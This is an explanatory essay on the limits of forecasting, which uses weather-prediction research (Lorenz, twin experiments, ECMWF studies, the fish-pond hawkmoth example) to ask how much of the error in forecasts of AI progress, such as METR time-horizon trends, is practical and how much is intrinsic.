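# Intrinsic and practical limits on forecasting AI development

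## Two kinds of limit and the sources of forecast error

Predictability is how well people can forecast a system's future states from its past and present ones. Meteorologists distinguish two limits on it. Practical predictability is how far ahead people can forecast with the models and data they have. Intrinsic predictability is how far ahead they could forecast with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect starting data. Better instruments and faster computers extend the practical limit but not the intrinsic one, which comes from the behaviour of the system itself. The distinction can also help in asking how much of the error in forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) people could remove.

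### The definitions in meteorology

In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues define intrinsic predictability as the ability to predict "given nearly perfect representation of the dynamical system" and nearly perfect initial and boundary conditions. Initial conditions are the state of the atmosphere when the forecast starts, and boundary conditions are the information the forecaster must supply from outside the modelled region. Zhang and colleagues attribute the intrinsic limit to chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until two almost identical atmospheres have quite different weather, and they hold that nothing can extend this limit. Practical predictability is how well forecasters can predict when the model and those same conditions carry "realistic uncertainties".

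They credit the division to two earlier works. Lorenz, in *Predictability* (1996), treated the rate at which errors grow with forecast range as the key to a system's predictability. Melhauser and Zhang (2012), in *Practical and intrinsic predictability of severe and convective weather at the mesoscales*, examined both limits for a single line of thunderstorms in June 2003. They ran many simulations from slightly different but realistic starting states. Most runs produced broad areas of severe storms, but they differed a good deal in how well they forecast the event.

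Hurricane track forecasts illustrate a practical limit. In 1990, the US National Hurricane Center's two-day forecasts of an Atlantic storm's position had a larger average error than its five-day forecasts did in 2016. Better models and observations made the improvement possible, so the atmosphere itself was not what limited forecasters in 1990. For individual thunderstorms, the limit seems to be intrinsic. No forecast can tell someone planning a garden wedding ten days ahead whether a particular storm will pass over the garden, and probably none ever will. When Zhang and colleagues started their simulations with errors a tenth the size of today's, the forecasts still lost all skill within three days for features smaller than 200 km. Large weather systems can be forecast further ahead, with a practical limit of about ten days and an intrinsic limit of about two weeks.

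It is less certain whether every system has an intrinsic limit. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry on *predictability* says only that limits "may" remain with arbitrarily accurate models and observations. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) places most systems of interest between an easily predicted mechanical clock and an unpredictable rolling die.

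A forecast limit also depends on how much error the user will accept. Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *The Ecological Forecast Limit Revisited*, note that a temperature forecast accurate to within 2°C may be good enough for general use but useless to a farmer with a crop at risk. Forecasts therefore stop being useful to the farmer at a shorter lead time (the interval between making a forecast and the time it describes).

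### What an AI forecast predicts

An AI forecast may predict a capability level at a given date, such as how hard a programming task the best system will manage at the end of next year. It may instead predict the date of an event, such as the arrival of an automated coder, a system that could take over the programming work of an AI company. Company targets often take this second form. For example, OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

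Many such forecasts start from one measure, the time horizon. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It assembles a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can check. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed as the length of the task. For the remainder it relies on expert estimates or on times from quality tests. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve running between 0 and 1, to the results, so that the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

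P(success) = 1 / (1 + (L / H)^b)

Here L is the length of the task in human time, b sets how sharply success falls off, and H is the 50% time horizon. When L equals H, the formula gives one half, so H can summarize the whole curve.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a system can run unattended. It also does not cleanly separate the tasks a system can do from those it cannot. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

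Because horizons have grown roughly exponentially, METR summarises their trend by a doubling time, the time the horizon takes to double. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about seven and a half doublings in 35 months, which makes one doubling every 4.7 months. (METR fits a line through many models and does not simply join two points.) With a starting horizon H₀ and a doubling time D, the forecast for a moment t months later is

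H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t / D)

and the same equation turned round gives the date at which the trend reaches some chosen horizon H*:

t = D × log₂(H* / H₀)

Suppose that H₀ is 12 hours, D is four months and H* is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The trend then reaches H* after 3.8 doublings, or about 15 months. The same curve therefore gives both forms of forecast, but forecasting an event also requires an assumption about which horizon corresponds to it. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, because METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work and its human completion times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project.

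In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that AI's time horizons are much shorter on real research work than on METR's benchmark, and that they are growing more slowly. If he is right, forecasters could predict the benchmark results correctly and still be wrong about real work, which is what people wanted them to forecast.

The scale itself also has problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for AI turned out to be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

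METR has been short of long tasks. METR (2026) reports that its January 2026 revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it still called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November it released a new version with far longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe that work for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and acknowledge in the rest of the title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

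### Where the error comes from

Wesselkamp and colleagues write a forecasting model as a function of an initial state, outside drivers and parameters, and add a term for error in the model's structure. In the trend equation above, H₀ is the initial state, D is a parameter, and the exponential form is the structure. Two further sources of error arise after the forecast is made.

- Initial-condition error is an error in the measured state from which a forecast starts. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came, Lee points out, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR little to bound its ability from above.
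- Parameter error is a wrong number in a model whose mathematical form is right. METR's older estimate of the doubling time was seven months, which multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year. After the January revision, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* put the current pace at about tenfold a year. A one-hour horizon would grow in twelve months to 3.3 hours at the older rate and to 10 hours at the newer.
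- Structural model error is a wrong mathematical form or a missing mechanism, which no choice of parameters can repair. A model with a fixed doubling time has no place for AI that speeds up AI research. Yet METR, in a report of November 2026 that The Indian Express summarises, estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.
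- Random shocks are unforeseen changes that enter after the forecast is made and that its model treats as chance. A possible case is o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024 and which Lee describes as the company's first "reasoning model". A forecaster who drew a trend line in early 2023 had no particular reason to put such a model at that date.
- Human choices are decisions on which the outcome depends, and uncertainty about them goes by the name of scenario uncertainty. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in developing the most advanced models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, The Indian Express reports, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Forecasts for 2028 depend in part on who prevails.

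Errors in the starting level and in the slope can differ greatly in size even when they come from the same data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor raises or lowers the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that would change the slope.

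Parameter errors and structural errors are harder to tell apart. If horizons always doubled at the faster rate and METR's early estimate was wrong, the revision corrected a parameter. But *METR Time Horizons* describes a pace that rose after 2023 and expects it to fall again in 2026 or 2027. In that case, assuming a constant rate was a structural error. The Anthropic result is ambiguous in the same way. A single jump to a new steady pace would require only a new value of D. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) describes a more worrying possibility, in which each model does more of the work on its successor, so each successor arrives sooner than the last and no value of D stays accurate for long. Outsiders would find it difficult to check METR's evidence for the role of AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning from the public report.

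### Which errors are practical and which may be intrinsic

Initial-condition, parameter and structural error all limit practical predictability, and people can reduce them by adding longer tasks, timing more human experts, collecting more years of data and writing better equations. Initial-condition error also sets the intrinsic limit for weather, because the atmosphere is chaotic and errors too small for anyone to remove grow until they ruin the forecast. Whether AI development amplifies small differences in a similar way is a separate question.

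Random shocks may be an intrinsic limit. *The intrinsic predictability of ecological time series* (Pennekamp, Iles and colleagues, 2019) offers a useful test by distinguishing lost information from new information. Lost information was present in the system's past but was discarded by poor measurement or processing, and ecologists can recover some of it with repeated measurements. New information was not present in the past, so no model could have used it. By this test, o1 is a mixed case. Staff at OpenAI must have known of it some time before December 2024, so for that period an outsider's ignorance was a practical limit. Earlier, perhaps nobody knew that the method would work, and the limit may have been intrinsic.

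Uncertainty about human choices does not fit neatly into either class. Some of it is practical, because a forecaster who knows more about a company's budget or a government's intentions will do better. Some of it concerns decisions that nobody has made yet, so there is nothing to measure. The people who will decide can also read the forecast and act differently because of it, whereas a weather forecast does not change the weather. A minister considering a law on AI decides their own vote rather than estimating it. Forecasters therefore often make conditional forecasts, giving one outcome if governments restrict development and another if they do not. Wesselkamp and colleagues cite a definition of ecological forecasts as "contingent on explicit scenarios".

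### Why the distinction matters

According to Xu and colleagues, knowing the ceiling on accuracy helps researchers judge whether to work on better forecasting methods. That work should be worthwhile if the best existing forecasts fall well short of the ceiling, but there is little to gain if they are already close to it, even where the forecasts are poor. A bad record alone does not show which case applies because, as Pennekamp and colleagues point out, a random system and a badly chosen model can produce the same failures.

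Practical limits on forecasting AI justify spending on better tests, more data from inside the companies and better models of progress. Intrinsic limits call for plans that work across many outcomes, such as plans tied to what a system can do rather than when it can do it. For example, according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has committed to having particular security and monitoring measures in place by the time its AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Such a rule does not require a long-range forecast, but it does require a sound measurement and enough warning to prepare.

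Meteorologists can estimate both limits. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, took the skill of existing forecasts as a lower bound on the predictability of the weather and used the instability of the atmosphere to estimate an upper bound. AI forecasters can score old forecasts to estimate something like the lower bound, but they have no accepted equations of AI progress from which to calculate the upper bound. It is therefore unclear whether intrinsic or practical limits now constrain AI forecasts, and whether wrong models cause more of the reducible error than wrong starting measurements do. Philosophers of science dispute the second question even for climate models.

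## How meteorologists measure the two limits

Meteorologists find the practical limit by scoring forecasts against the weather that followed. They estimate the intrinsic limit by simulating the atmosphere on a computer, introducing a small error and seeing how long it takes to ruin the forecast. They use simulations because finding this limit from real forecasts would require a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect starting data, which nobody has.

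### Why better measurements eventually stop helping

The simplest assumption is that errors double at a fixed rate. If E₀ is the starting error and D is the doubling time, the error after t days is

E(t) = E₀ × 2^(t / D)

and the forecast stays useful until the error reaches E*, the largest that the user will accept:

t = D × log₂(E* / E₀)

*Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (Shen, Pielke and colleagues, 2023) quotes an example from Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A typical error in measured temperature is about 1°C. If it doubles every four days, it reaches 4°C after eight days, which most users would tolerate, and 32°C after twenty days, which they would not. Halving the starting error to 0.5°C would delay the 4°C error from day 8 to day 12, and each further halving would delay it by another four days. Each halving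 is harder than the last, but in principle forecasters could keep reducing the error and forecast as far ahead as they liked, so a system of this kind has no intrinsic limit.

The four-day figure came from *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model* (Lorenz, 1965), which represented the whole atmosphere with 28 numbers. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), Lorenz argued that the real atmosphere behaves differently. According to him, some fluids obey exact laws, yet no observer could tell them apart from fluids that behave partly at random, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in the position of a large storm system takes days to double, but an error in a thunderstorm takes hours or less, and the small errors then disturb the larger features around them. He calculated that even if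 forecasters observed the large features perfectly, uncertainty about the small ones would within about a day produce large-scale errors as big as those in the observations of the time.

The argument comes down to a sum. Divide the weather into scales, each containing features half the size of those in the scale above. An error that begins at a very small scale grows until the forecast for features of that size is no better than a guess. It then spoils the next scale up, and so on to the largest. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, went back over Lorenz's model and explain that each of these steps takes about 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, as long as the step at the scale above. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the step at the largest scale takes 4 days. The steps below it then take 2.5 days, 1.6 days, 1 day, 15 hours and so on, and the total is

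4 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = 4 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 11 days

Forecasters who observe only the four largest scales can see about 9 days ahead. Observing a fifth scale gains them 15 hours, and by the tenth scale the gain is an hour and a half. All the scales below the fourth, however many there are, add less than two days between them. (Lorenz's own sum came to slightly over two weeks.)

The factor of 0.63 depends on how the atmosphere's energy of motion divides between large and small features. Let k be the wavenumber, which is higher for smaller features, and let E(k) now stand for the energy at that wavenumber. The only combination of the two that has the units of time is

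time ∝ (k³ E(k))^(−1/2)

If E(k) falls off as k^(−5/3), this time is proportional to k^(−2/3), so halving the size of a feature multiplies the time by 0.63. If E(k) falls off more steeply, as k^(−3), the time doesn't depend on k. Every step then takes equally long, so the sum is infinite and each improvement again gains forecasters a fixed amount of time. Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, notes that the atmosphere's energy follows roughly the −3 law for large weather systems and the −5/3 law for smaller features, so the small features make the limit finite.

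Mathematicians have proved that, for a viscous fluid moving in two dimensions, a small enough starting error keeps the error at any chosen later time as small as one likes. This seems to conflict with Lorenz's result. Leung and colleagues reconcile the two by noting that the proof helps a forecaster only if the model includes eddies so small that viscosity smooths them away, and atmospheric models are too coarse for this by at least seven or eight orders of magnitude. They conclude that the range of prediction is finite in practice even where the equations set no limit. So even an intrinsic limit can depend partly on a judgment about what people will ever be able to observe and compute.

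### Identical-twin experiments

Meteorologists usually measure the intrinsic limit with an identical-twin experiment. They run a weather model from a starting state, then make a tiny change to that state and run the model again. The first run represents the real weather and the second represents the forecast. Both runs use the same equations, so the forecast has a perfect model, and any difference between the runs must have grown from the initial change. The forecast reaches the limit when the two runs differ as much as the weather on two randomly chosen days at the same time of year.

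Judt used a global model with a 4 km grid, fine enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly. He ran it for 21 days of October and November 2012, then started three more runs at five-day intervals, each with random noise added to the temperatures. The noise was typically a hundredth of a degree, far smaller than any real measurement error. For the first two days, the differences from the original run grew quickly, mainly through thunderstorms and similar features, roughly as the −5/3 law implies. From day 2 to day 13 they grew more slowly, along with the large storm systems. Judt put the limit for the lower atmosphere at two to three weeks and thought the fast early growth confirmed Lorenz's theory. Limited computing resources restricted him to three pairs of runs, all from a single autumn.

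### Lorenz's comparison of twins with real forecasts

A twin experiment leaves out model error by design. In 1982 Lorenz found a way to measure that error by comparing the divergence of twins with the errors of real forecasts. He used 100 days of daily forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), starting in December 1980, for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars (roughly 5.5 km).

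Lorenz needed no new simulations because the centre's existing forecasts could serve as twin simulations. On a Monday, for example, the centre had two estimates of that day's weather, one derived from new observations and one forecast on Sunday. The two differed slightly, and the model ran forward from both. By comparing Monday's forecast for Tuesday with Sunday's forecast for Tuesday, Lorenz could see how much the difference had grown in a day. He did the same for ranges of up to ten days.

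The smallest differences, of about 25 metres, took 3.5 days to double. Larger ones grew more slowly and levelled off at about 110 metres. Lorenz fitted them with the equation

dE/dt = a E (1 − E)

where E is the error as a fraction of its final level and a is the growth rate of small errors. The fit gave a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors. Real forecast errors, which he found by comparing each forecast with the observed weather, grew about twice as fast as twin differences of the same size. Both kinds of error include the growth of starting errors, but only the real ones include the model's own departures from the atmosphere. Lorenz therefore treated the gap as a measure of how much a better model could still gain. (On some later estimates model error is the larger part: Orrell (2002), in *Role of the metric in forecast error growth*, reports that it contributes most when forecasters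 measure error as total energy.)

Lorenz concluded that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. That is roughly what happened. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues put the useful range of ECMWF's forecasts at about ten days, up from seven days 30 years earlier. A perfect model might reach beyond two weeks, but Lorenz also described a pessimistic possibility, that more realistic models might show errors doubling faster. The gap would then close both because real forecasts improved and because the estimated limit fell.

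Meteorologists still use the method. Magnusson (2026), in *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, applied it to recent ECMWF forecasts and used the same error-growth equation to discuss forecasts by machine-learning models. He found that forecasts have improved substantially since 1982 but that forecasts of weather near the ground still have considerable errors.

### What a tenfold improvement would gain

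Zhang and colleagues asked how much further ahead forecasters could predict the weather with much better starting data. They used ECMWF's 9-km model to run ten 20-day forecasts from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The ten starting states differed by about as much as ECMWF's real uncertainty about the atmosphere. They then repeated the forecasts with the starting differences cut to a tenth. All the forecasts used the same model, so these were twin experiments with ten forecasts instead of two.

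With today's errors in the starting data, it took 10 to 12 days for the runs to differ as much as randomly chosen days. With errors a tenth as large, it took 14 or 15 days. By a conventional score for useful skill, forecasts were useful for about 10 days with today's errors and 13 to 15 days with the smaller ones, so a tenfold improvement in the starting data would gain up to five days. On 8 January 2016, northern Europe was unusually cold. The main forecast from 15 days earlier, at the end of that range, missed the cold altogether. Another forecast that started from almost the same state predicted that northern Europe would be slightly warm and most of the United States extremely cold.

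The gains shrink as Lorenz's theory implies they should. From their results Zhang and colleagues infer that cutting the starting error by 20% would gain about one day and cutting it by half about two. If every halving were worth two days, a tenfold cut, which is 3.3 halvings, would gain more than six. The simulations gave three to five. To describe this, Zhang and colleagues used a version of Lorenz's 1982 equation with one more term:

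dE/dt = (a E + b)(1 − E)

Here b is the rate at which errors arise from small features such as thunderstorms even when the starting error is almost nil. Without b, an error that starts near zero can stay near zero for as long as one likes. With it, a forecast that starts from no error at all still has, while E is small, an error of

E(t) = (b / a)(e^(at) − 1)

which reaches any given level in a finite time. According to the fitted equation, cutting the errors far below a tenth of today's might add only hours or even minutes to the forecast. Zhang and colleagues did not simulate errors that small, so this last result depends on the equation continuing to hold.

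They also checked whether the result was specific to ECMWF's model. With a differently designed US model on a 3-km grid, they could run only one pair of twins, for ten days. The pair diverged at a rate well within the range of the ECMWF runs. One pair provides more evidence than it may seem to, because each hemisphere has between five and ten large weather systems at any moment and the run covered winter in the north and summer in the south, but all of that evidence comes from the same ten days.

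Selz, Riemer and Craig, in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability*, did simulate the very small errors. They took twelve cases spread over a year and ran each from five slightly different starting states, with errors at 100%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 0.1% of today's level. Their 40-km grid was too coarse for thunderstorms, so they added random variation to represent them. Again, better starting data could add at most four or five days. Cutting the errors to 10% achieved nearly all of that gain, and cutting them further to 0.1% added little.

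They also worked out which processes made the errors grow. When the starting errors are as large as today's, most of the growth happens in the large-scale flow of dry air, and small errors from thunderstorms hardly matter because larger errors are already there. When the starting errors are tiny, thunderstorms dominate, and their errors grow faster than exponentially and spread to larger scales. A forecaster can therefore tell from how errors grow which limit is closer. On average, today's forecasts are still in the practical regime. Durran and Gingrich (2014) came to a similar view from simulations of two winter storms, in which the largest starting errors were in the largest features. They suggest that such errors may often limit even forecasts of fairly small-scale weather.

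### A claim of skill beyond 30 days

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) dispute the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model that learned to forecast from records of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They started a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would have improved the forecast. They made those changes and repeated the process many times, at first matching only two days of weather and then lengthening the period three days at a time.

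They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, matching up to 14 days of weather. The adjusted starting states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times they continued to 32 days. Those forecasts were useful by the conventional score for 27.5 days and retained detectable skill for 33 days. The adjustments were no larger than typical errors in the recorded state of the atmosphere. On average they strengthened the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, which other evidence suggests is too weak in the records. Vonich and Hakim take this as a sign that the method was correcting real errors.

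However, finding the adjusted starting states required knowing the weather they were to predict, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such states exist. They also define the limit as the time beyond which no change to the starting state reduces the error, whereas in a twin experiment it is the time at which nearly identical states have become as different as random ones. These limits can differ, because a system may have a starting state that leads to an excellent 30-day forecast while nearby states, which no instrument could tell from it, lead to different weather. GraphCast itself behaves this way. When Vonich and Hakim ran twin experiments in it, small differences doubled about once a day.

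They do have an argument that connects their result to the older definition. GraphCast's grid is too coarse to represent thunderstorms. If errors at that scale ruin large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no starting state on the grid should produce a forecast that follows the real atmosphere for a month. Some do, so small errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought. However, the optimisation had access to the later weather, so it could have picked large-scale changes that happened to compensate for the missing small-scale effects.

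A test in another machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, suggests that much of the gain was specific to GraphCast. Four days ahead, the adjusted starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, and some of the Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. Vonich and Hakim's earlier study of a single heatwave in 2021 had found similar gains in both models, but that result did not hold in the larger sample. Part of the shortfall arises because Pangu-Weather can take in only half of the adjusted data. But Vonich and Hakim agree that their changes to the starting states partly compensate for GraphCast's own faults, so the changes corrected model error as well as starting error.

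It is also doubtful that researchers can learn anything about the intrinsic limit from machine-learning models. Selz and Craig ran twin forecasts in Pangu-Weather in 2023 and, as Vonich and Hakim report, did not find the rapid early growth of small-scale errors that physics-based models show. Selz and colleagues reached the same conclusion about GraphCast and two other models. All four, they write, "incorrectly suggest infinite predictability", and the two they examined most closely blur features smaller than about 1,000 km. Vonich and Hakim reply that the missing growth may not be a defect if large-scale errors are what matter in the real atmosphere too. Neither side can settle this with GraphCast, because it leaves out the processes they disagree about.

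### Where the two-week figure came from

Shen and colleagues accept that the atmosphere's predictability is finite but argue that the two-week limit has a weaker basis than most meteorologists suppose. They trace it to a 1966 report by a committee under Jule Charney, which was arguing for an expensive international programme of weather observation. The committee had three models of the global atmosphere. Small errors did not grow in one, doubled in ten days in another, and doubled in five days in the third. The committee preferred the five-day figure, which made one-week forecasts look promising, two-week forecasts borderline and one-month forecasts hopeless.

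Lorenz's 1969 theory then seemed to explain the number, although his model had no friction and none of the temperature contrasts from which large storms draw their energy. The main objection to it, described in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows with many scales of motion* (Rotunno and Snyder, 2008), is that Lorenz combined the −5/3 energy law with an equation for two-dimensional flow that produces the −3 law when driven at large scales. Leung and colleagues defend the combination, arguing that predictability depends much more on the energy law than on the equation. Lorenz also had doubts. When he returned to the model in 1984, features 625 to 1,250 km across became unpredictable after a day and a half, much too soon to fit the performance of real forecasts. Changing the assumed distribution of energy extended this to six days.

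In a preprint, *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*, Shen and colleagues (2024) go further and question the sum itself. They report that Lorenz's data do not reliably show the constant factor of 2^(−2/3), and that whether the sum is finite depends on how the scales are divided. The arithmetic supports the second claim, because the times add up to a finite total if each scale has twice the wavenumber of the one before (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), but to an infinite total if the wavenumber rises by one at each step (1, 2, 3, 4 and so on).

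An anonymous referee objected that the steps can't be chosen freely, because the physics of turbulence requires them to be proportional to the size of the feature. The referee added that the same reasoning explains how energy passes from large eddies to small ones in a finite time, as experiments show it does. The referee seems to be right about the steps, because the time in the formula is roughly how long an error takes to spread to features of about twice the size, and nothing suggests that an error needs as long to move up by a single wavenumber.

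The journal's editor, Olivier Talagrand, found no mistake in the mathematics but considered much of it unnecessary, and pointed out that Zhang and colleagues had found a similar limit by a different method. Shen replied that their study cannot confirm Lorenz's formula because its growth equation has adjustable numbers with no physical interpretation. This is a fair criticism of the extrapolation to near-zero error, but it does not affect the 14 or 15 days that Zhang and colleagues got directly from their simulations. The case for a limit of about two weeks now depends much more on modern twin experiments than on the arguments of the 1960s.

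### An estimate made inside a model

Twin experiments measure how fast errors grow in a model, and researchers then assume that errors in the atmosphere grow at the same rate. Lorenz (1975) stated that theory guarantees the eventual loss of predictability but "says nothing about the rate of decay". He had to run models to estimate the rate, and the estimate changed as the models changed. The doubling times below come from Lorenz and from Shen and colleagues.

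| Model | Doubling time of small errors |
|---|---|
| Leith, early 1960s | no growth |
| Smagorinsky, early 1960s | 10 days |
| Mintz, early 1960s | 5 days |
| Lorenz, 28 variables, 1965 | 4 days |
| Smagorinsky, nine levels with moisture, 1969 | 3 days |
| ECMWF, 15 levels, 1982 | 2.4 days |

If meteorologists in 1965 had had only Leith's model, they would have concluded from a twin experiment that weather forecasting has no intrinsic limit. Later models added moisture and finer detail, and errors grew faster in them, much as in Lorenz's pessimistic scenario. The choice of model still matters a lot. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which errors took 20 to 25 days to level off in a full model but 65 to 70 days in a stripped-down version. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports that in one set of idealised equations, interactions among many small features can make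 the large-scale flow more predictable, the opposite of what Lorenz described.

Estimating error growth without a weather model still requires assumptions. In another study from 1969, Lorenz used weather records alone, but he had to assume an equation for the growth curve to extend his estimate to very small errors. He later described the results as "reasonable, although not readily verifiable".

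The agreement among Judt, Zhang and Selz is good evidence that the two-week limit is not specific to one model. It is weaker evidence that the atmosphere itself has this limit, because physics-based models have much in common and could share an error. Zhang and colleagues say that future models may change the estimate, and they think it is more likely to fall than rise because finer models will contain more of the small instabilities that make errors grow.

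This problem would be severe for anyone who looked for an intrinsic limit on AI forecasts in the same way. Suppose a forecaster ran the trend equation for time horizons twice, with starting horizons 10% apart. The equation multiplies both by the same factor, so they would still be 10% apart after a year or after twenty. This result follows from the choice of an exponential curve with a fixed doubling time and would be the same however AI development really behaves, so it doesn't show that small errors in measuring today's AI systems can never ruin a forecast.

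## Why a wrong model can do more harm than a wrong starting point

Identical-twin experiments leave out model error, so they cannot show what happens when a forecaster's equations are wrong. In *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) used a thought experiment about fish and concluded that a very small error in a model's structure can ruin forecasts that an error in the starting data would not have ruined. Other philosophers dispute how far the result applies beyond the fish example, and the evidence from weather forecasting is mixed.

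### The fish pond

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being that knows the exact state of the world and every law governing it, and can therefore calculate the whole future. Frigg and colleagues give this being two apprentices. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equations but can measure the starting state only roughly. The Freshman Apprentice's measurements are equally rough, and his equations are also slightly wrong.

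The demon asks them both to forecast the fish population of a pond. Let r be the population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, and let each generation last a week. The Freshman uses an equation called the logistic map (not the S-shaped logistic curve that METR fits to its test results):

next r = 4r(1 − r)

Under this rule the population grows when fish are scarce and crashes when the pond is crowded. The true rule is

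next r = (1 − ε) × 4r(1 − r) + ε × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

with ε = 0.1. If ε were zero, the two rules would be the same. The second looks much more complicated than the first, but some algebra reduces it to a small correction. If the Freshman's rule gives y for next week, the true value is

y − 0.02 × y(1 − y)

The correction is largest when y is 0.5, where the true population is 0.495, so the Freshman's model is never wrong by more than 0.005 over a single week. The error is structural because he cannot remove it by replacing the 4 with another number. His curve needs the 4 to peak at exactly 1, as the true curve does, but the true curve lies below his almost everywhere else.

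The logistic map is chaotic, and on average it doubles a small difference between two populations every week. Suppose the Freshman has a stroke of luck and starts from exactly the right population, 0.2. Working through the two rules gives these values:

| Week | Freshman's model | True population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 |
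| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 |

His starting measurement was perfect, but after eight weeks he expects the pond to be less than half full when it is almost full.

Both apprentices know that single forecasts of a chaotic system fail, so they forecast probabilities instead. To represent uncertainty about the starting population, Frigg and colleagues ran an ensemble of 1,024 slightly different starting values forward under each rule. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 equal bins and counted the values in each. The apprentices' distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. By then, the Senior's distribution still covered the true population, while the Freshman's gave it almost no probability and gave a high probability to populations that did not occur.

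To check that they had not picked an unlucky starting point, Frigg and colleagues repeated the calculation from 2,048 random ones. They measured the disagreement between the two distributions by the relative entropy,

S = Σ p_F × ln(p_F / p_T)

where p_F is the Freshman's probability for a bin, p_T is the probability under the true rule, and the sum runs over all the bins. S is zero when the distributions are identical, and in this set-up it could not exceed about 10.4. The original example scored 8.23 at eight weeks. Almost half of the repeats scored 7 or more, and the Freshman's probabilities were in line with the Senior's in only about a quarter.

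At four weeks the Freshman's probabilities look good enough to use, so he opens a casino. Customers bet on which bin the population will be in four weeks later, and he pays out at the reciprocal of his probability, so small errors are expensive. If he gives a bin a 1% chance when the true chance is 5%, a £1 bet on it pays £100 one time in twenty, or £5 on average. Nine customers with £1,000 each follow a mechanical strategy: one always stakes a tenth of his money on outcomes the casino gives a probability between 1/2 and 1, the next on outcomes between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on. None of them knows anything that the Freshman doesn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven had multiplied their money at least tenfold and two had gone bust. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1 million and ran it from each of the 2,048 starting points. Most casinos failed within a few rounds, and none lasted beyond about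 40.

### Why forecasting probabilities does not repair a wrong model

The Senior's problem has a remedy. She cannot say what the population will be, but she can run an ensemble and trust the probabilities that come out. Frigg and colleagues argue that the Freshman has no equivalent remedy, because every member of his ensemble follows the same wrong rule. They conclude that structural error, not sensitivity to the starting state, is what really limits prediction. They call the effect of a small structural error the hawkmoth effect, a name that Erica Thompson, then a doctoral student at Imperial College London, coined by analogy with the butterfly effect of chaos. (Hawkmoths are better camouflaged.)

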